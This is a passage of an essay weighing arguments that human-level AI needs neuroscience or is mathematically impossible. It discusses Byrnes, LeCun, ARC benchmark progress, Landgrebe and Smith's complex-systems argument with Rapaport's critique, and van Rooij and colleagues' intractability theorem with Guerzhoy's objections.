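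Byrnes accepts that much of the brain may be hopeless to explain in detail. One of his examples is a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have known its wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. But its function is simple. It produces a rhythm, which anyone can program in a single line of code. Byrnes thinks that if any circuit does something useful, however strange its machinery, people should be able to work out what it does and program that in their own way.

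Byrnes is most confident about the cortex. In a later series, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he suggests that over 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, "learns from scratch", meaning that its useful contents come from experience rather than the genome. If so, an engineer needs the learning algorithm but not the contents. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than a full account of a worm with 100 neurons. He reasons that anyone can name the abilities that make up human intelligence, while a worm's neurons may serve purposes nobody would think of.

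This is a serious answer to Allen and Greaves, who asked for an understanding of every facet of the brain. It also explains why the failure to model the roundworm may be weak evidence about AI. But the answer depends on the cortex having a fairly simple algorithm that people can recognize. Byrnes called his belief that researchers already vaguely understand this algorithm a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and he admitted that plenty of neuroscientists disagree. Zador's emphasis on innate structure is one reason to doubt it.

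The gap in efficiency between AI and the brain is also little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because if a single discovery is missing, it could come next year or in 50 years. Byrnes infers from the brain's efficiency that a much better algorithm is yet to be found, and guesses that it might run on one gaming computer. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same gap and concludes that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

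Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, but the remedy he works on is an engineering one. He is sometimes counted among the defenders of brain science because he criticises language models so prominently, and he did sign the 2022 paper in favour of NeuroAI. His approach is to have networks learn from video and other sensory data to predict the important features of what will happen next, rather than every pixel, and to plan using these predictions. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its text. He is using the child as proof that such learning is possible, which requires no help from neuroscientists. Asterisk notes that his design overlaps with Byrnes's picture of the brain, so if it works, both men could claim some credit.

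### Gaps that have closed, and results that would count

The obvious reply to the reduced objection is that people have made similar claims before. Allen and Greaves thought that common-sense inferences would require new theories of cognition. François Chollet designed the first ARC benchmark, which asks for the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, to expose what scaling could not supply. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI scored below 20% on it for five years, until 2024. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in about six months. Each time, engineers made progress without a new discovery about the brain, by improving the training, letting models reason for longer or giving them better tools.

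This record should make us suspicious of claims that the next gap needs a new principle, but it doesn't prove that the gap will close. Benchmarks are a biased sample of what machines can't do because, like METR's tasks, they favour work that is easy to score and therefore easy to train on. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that companies can end up targeting even a carefully designed test as their training data expands. Continual learning and household robotics are harder to score. Some gaps have also barely narrowed. Patel thinks it's unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, since companies have improved models mainly with more and better data.

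To show that the remaining gaps call for brain science, a result would have to show that engineers needed a discovery about the brain, not just that it helped them. Suppose neuroscientists discover a new learning rule in the cortex and a team builds it into a network. After hearing 50 million words once, the network does as well as a five-year-old, including at forming questions, but it fails without the rule. That would show that the discovery was useful. If well-funded rivals who ignored it then failed for years to match the result, it would be reasonable to conclude that engineers had needed it, although someone might still find another way later.

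The objection would be much weaker if a team using only ideas from machine learning had achieved the same scores, or if a robot learned a new household job from an afternoon's demonstration after ordinary training on a larger scale. AI systems might also find the missing algorithm themselves, which Patel describes as the companies' plan. They could do this by studying brains or by trying out thousands of designs, but only the first would do much to support the case for brain science.

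If AI progress stopped for ten years, skeptics would still have to show that further progress required understanding the brain, because a shortage of data, money or good engineering ideas could also have stopped it.

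## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible without a model of the mind

Since 2022, two groups have argued on mathematical grounds that engineers will not build human-level AI, however well the next models perform. This claim is much stronger than that of Allen and Greaves, who expected only a long delay. Unlike a claim of delay, it doesn't depend on how fast research moves, which is hard to measure. But it has to rule out every method anyone might invent, and a single working machine would refute it.

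### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) argues that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The university announced the book with the words "not by 2025, not ever" in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). The book has also been taken seriously outside philosophy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader who wanted the best technical case against imminent AI catastrophe settled on it.

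William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, reconstructs the argument. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, presents it, slightly condensed, it runs:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
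4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to do this.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Step 2 makes a model of the mind necessary. Kurzweil believed something similar when he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The success of deep learning is the main reason to doubt step 2. If engineers can get the same abilities another way, the conclusion does not follow even if step 4 is true.

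Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, which follow strict rules and are therefore almost exactly predictable. They describe complex systems as non-ergodic, so averages lose important information. Suppose a gambler's money grows by 50% whenever she wins a coin toss and shrinks by 40% whenever she loses. The average gain per toss is 5%, but one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. The average over many gamblers is therefore a bad guide to what happens to one of them over time. They also describe complex systems as non-Markovian, meaning that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. For example, what a person tells their brother today may depend on a quarrel ten years ago.

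These difficulties are real, but neither shows that modelling is impossible. A transformer, for example, can take thousands of earlier words into account.

Landgrebe and Smith also describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If that is part of the definition, step 4 is true by stipulation, but step 1 then requires showing that nobody can model the brain that well, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Pointing out that the brain has billions of interacting parts is not enough to show this. Rapaport adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic".

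### Their answer about training

Landgrebe and Smith anticipated the objection that nobody has to write the model down because training can find it. In passages that Rapaport quotes, they denied that people can "write down or automatically generate" accurate equations for most natural processes. A network learns from a sample, and they held that for language there is "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". They thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data for a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They expected machines to fail by asking a routine question in reply to a cry for help, or by missing a pun.

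The first edition appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and this part has held up poorly. Language models now respond sensibly in most conversations and understand many puns. They still make mistakes, so they don't strictly refute a claim about every possible conversation, but people also respond inappropriately in some conversations.

Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that measurements of complex systems yield data "to which no predictive model can be made to fit". Language models are direct counterexamples, at least if "fit" has its usual meaning, because engineers fitted them to text that people wrote and they predict new text well. Another counterexample is DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on about four decades of weather records. Weather involves turbulence, which Landgrebe and Smith count among the simplest complex systems. In 2023 GraphCast beat the leading conventional system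 on most measures in forecasts up to ten days ahead.

*Show Notes for Episode 3*, from a podcast interview with Landgrebe, reports his view that language models absorb surface regularities and produce persuasive language without grasping meaning in open contexts. Rapaport also thinks that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes. They may be right, but this is a different objection from the book's, which was that machines would be unable to do certain things, not that they would do them without understanding.

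The difference matters because Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general AI. If mastery means using language as well as people do, today's models come close enough to cast doubt on the argument. If it requires further understanding that doesn't show in a machine's use of language, no performance could count as evidence against the argument. Human-level AI depends on what a machine can do, so it doesn't require that further understanding.

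### Rapaport's criticism

Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. Their own example is the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build another program that stops exactly when the first one predicts that it won't, which is a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the existence of human-level AI. Rapaport argues that they show, at most, that nobody can model the brain with the mathematics we have.

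They reply in the book that the missing mathematics would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they name Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as leading physicists who have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. People before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. But the known laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and they don't rule out a thinking machine. If the mind depends wholly on the brain, the brain also shows that a thinking machine is possible, and there is no similar example of perpetual motion.

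Rapaport also rejects step 2, because he thinks a simulation that matches the brain's results would be enough. People differ, so there is no generic human brain to emulate, and he thinks a machine only has to perform somewhere within the human range.

This also weakens one of the book's more technical arguments, that even an approximate model of a complex system fails because its errors grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a thousand doubles every day, after ten days it is about as large as the quantity being predicted. Errors that grow like this would stop a machine from predicting what a particular person will say next month, but a machine with human-level ability only has to say something sensible. Even an exact copy of that person would soon say different things from the original if one of them slept badly, and both would still be intelligent.

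Landgrebe and Smith often ask more of AI than people can do. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a general AI that replaces people in complex tasks, and they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers are nowhere near that reliable, and that the useful comparison is the number of serious accidents. People get by with incomplete models of the world. A balloonist doesn't need to track every atom of gas in her balloon, and the extra information would only distract her. Defining general intelligence to require perfect prediction rules out people as well as AI.

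Rapaport thinks that deep learning alone may well be insufficient, and favours combining it with hand-written programs for reasoning and common sense, so he isn't defending scaling. If deep learning is insufficient, he argues, that is a problem for researchers to work on, not a proof that they will fail.

According to its publisher's description, the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument.

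### A theorem about learning from people

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues offer a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle think. But they argue that building such a machine by learning from data is intractable, meaning the work grows too fast as the problem gets larger.

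Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes 100² steps needs 10,000, which any computer can manage, while one that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 10³⁰, and each extra unit of size doubles that number. The group concludes that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. "Impossible" here means that building one would take an infeasible amount of computation, which is a weaker claim than Landgrebe and Smith's but far stronger than Allen and Greaves's.

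The learner in their thought experiment is an engineer named Dr. Ingenia. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. From these she tries to find a program, small enough for her computer's memory, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n ones and zeros.
- A(s) is the behaviour the program chooses in that situation.
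- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the required improvement over chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them. Picking at random succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the required improvement over chance is 1/n², or 0.01 percentage points, Dr. Ingenia's program only has to succeed 1.01% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

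van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier in other ways. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Rapaport's complaint about perfection therefore doesn't apply to them. If learning is intractable even under these conditions, they reason, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

### How the proof works

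The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a promise that one of the two is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

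van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve this one:

1. Suppose she has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour".
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on new strings, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

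All of these steps are fast, so together they would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara showed that no fast way exists, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist either.

### Human behaviour or any data at all?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof goes wrong when it applies Dr. Ingenia's method to the labelled strings. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that her method only has to work on human behaviour. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, and nobody has shown that people behave like the difficult sources. A method could therefore learn from people and still fail on those strings.

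The formal version of the problem requires a method that works on every such source. The proof can work with that requirement, but it then shows only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can do. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and it isn't specific to people.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to the ImageNet photographs instead of human behaviour. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no network can learn to classify the photographs, which networks have done since 2012. He acknowledges a remote possibility that ImageNet is intractable in some technical sense and that engineers succeeded anyway. He therefore adds that the proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, a task that is certainly easy.

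This is a strong objection. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to perception, language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind, but their proof uses no facts about people, so it gives no reason why people should be harder to learn from than photographs. They could reply that ImageNet is a narrow task, while human vision has to cope with an unlimited variety of scenes, but the proof doesn't use that variety either.

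The proof uses worst-case analysis, which measures how a method performs on the hardest cases. A famous intractable problem is deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", can all be met at once. If every condition mentions at most two people, a computer can solve even a very long list quickly. Knowing that some lists are hard therefore doesn't show that a particular list is hard. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language.

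Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired. With enough patience, people can carry out complicated procedures, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the strings. For example, a spy who encrypts messages with a secret random key produces text that no learner can predict. But another person couldn't predict it either, so failing to predict it is no sign of subhuman intelligence. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and then show that the unlearnable part matters. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-level AI unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

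### What existing systems show

van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that AI already works well. They answer that today's systems are "decoys", which look human in casual tests and turn out to be quite different in rigorous ones. They also write that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations".

That last phrase is compatible with excellent performance. If a situation takes 100 bits to describe, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a program that handled 99% of them correctly would still get about 10²⁸ wrong. The group's argument also uses two different standards. The theorem concerns programs that do barely better than chance, while the rigorous tests are meant to detect any substantial difference from people. A language model can fail many of those tests and still do far better than chance. When GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute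 conversations, it was choosing its replies from an enormous number of possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

The group could reply that such conversations are too simple to count, since the theorem allows success when n is small. But a chat of 1,000 characters usually takes about 8,000 bits to store, so n isn't small in any obvious sense. Such results describe how the computation required grows as problems get larger without limit, but don't establish the size at which it becomes unmanageable. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues more generally that complexity theory mostly concerns fully general solutions and sets no practical limits on AI or on people.

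No existing system is a counterexample to the theorem, because success on one kind of data can't refute a claim about all kinds. But language models do count against the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw from it, that systems trained on human data fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately". Their conclusion is also very hard to test, because they write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If every good result means only that the test was too easy, no result could show that they were wrong.

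Their definition of general AI, a system that can use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, creates a similar difficulty. Nobody has shown that a person can do this for every problem, and no finite number of tests could show it for a machine. A machine that did most intellectual tasks as well as people might never meet that definition, but it would still be human-level in the ordinary sense.

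### Where a model of the mind would come in

The theorem does not involve a model of the mind, so the argument makes one necessary only with the extra premise that human behaviour can't be learnable without knowledge of how people think. Guerzhoy's discussion of inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others, shows why this premise is doubtful. Designers built convolutional networks with the bias that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, which is a fact about pictures, not about how people think. Engineers may never find a bias that is good enough for human-level AI, but nobody has proved that they can't, or that they would have to get it from cognitive science.

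*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses human evolution to challenge this argument. People came about through a physical process without a designer, so if producing beings with human-level language is intractable, either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened on Earth or the standard assumptions about intractability are false. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt the assumptions. But he leaves out the possibility that a problem can be intractable in general and still be solved once, as evolution did with one kind of brain and an enormous amount of time. A single success doesn't show how the work grows with the size of the problem, just as a worst-case theorem doesn't show that a particular case is hard. Human evolution is still good evidence that the task isn't impossible, but very little evidence that engineers can do it with the resources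 they have.

The theorem doesn't support trying to build human-level AI by understanding the brain either. In earlier work, van Rooij and others had proved a similar result about explaining minds. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), they imagined a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who knows how some systems behave and something about their inner workings, and found that inferring the cognitive processes that explain the behaviour is intractable too.

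van Rooij and colleagues don't conclude that cognitive scientists should give up. They recommend slow, careful theoretical work, and accept that its results will always be incomplete. That is sensible advice, but it shows that they don't treat an intractable problem as a reason to expect no progress. If scientists can make headway on explaining minds despite one theorem, engineers may be able to make headway on building them despite the other.
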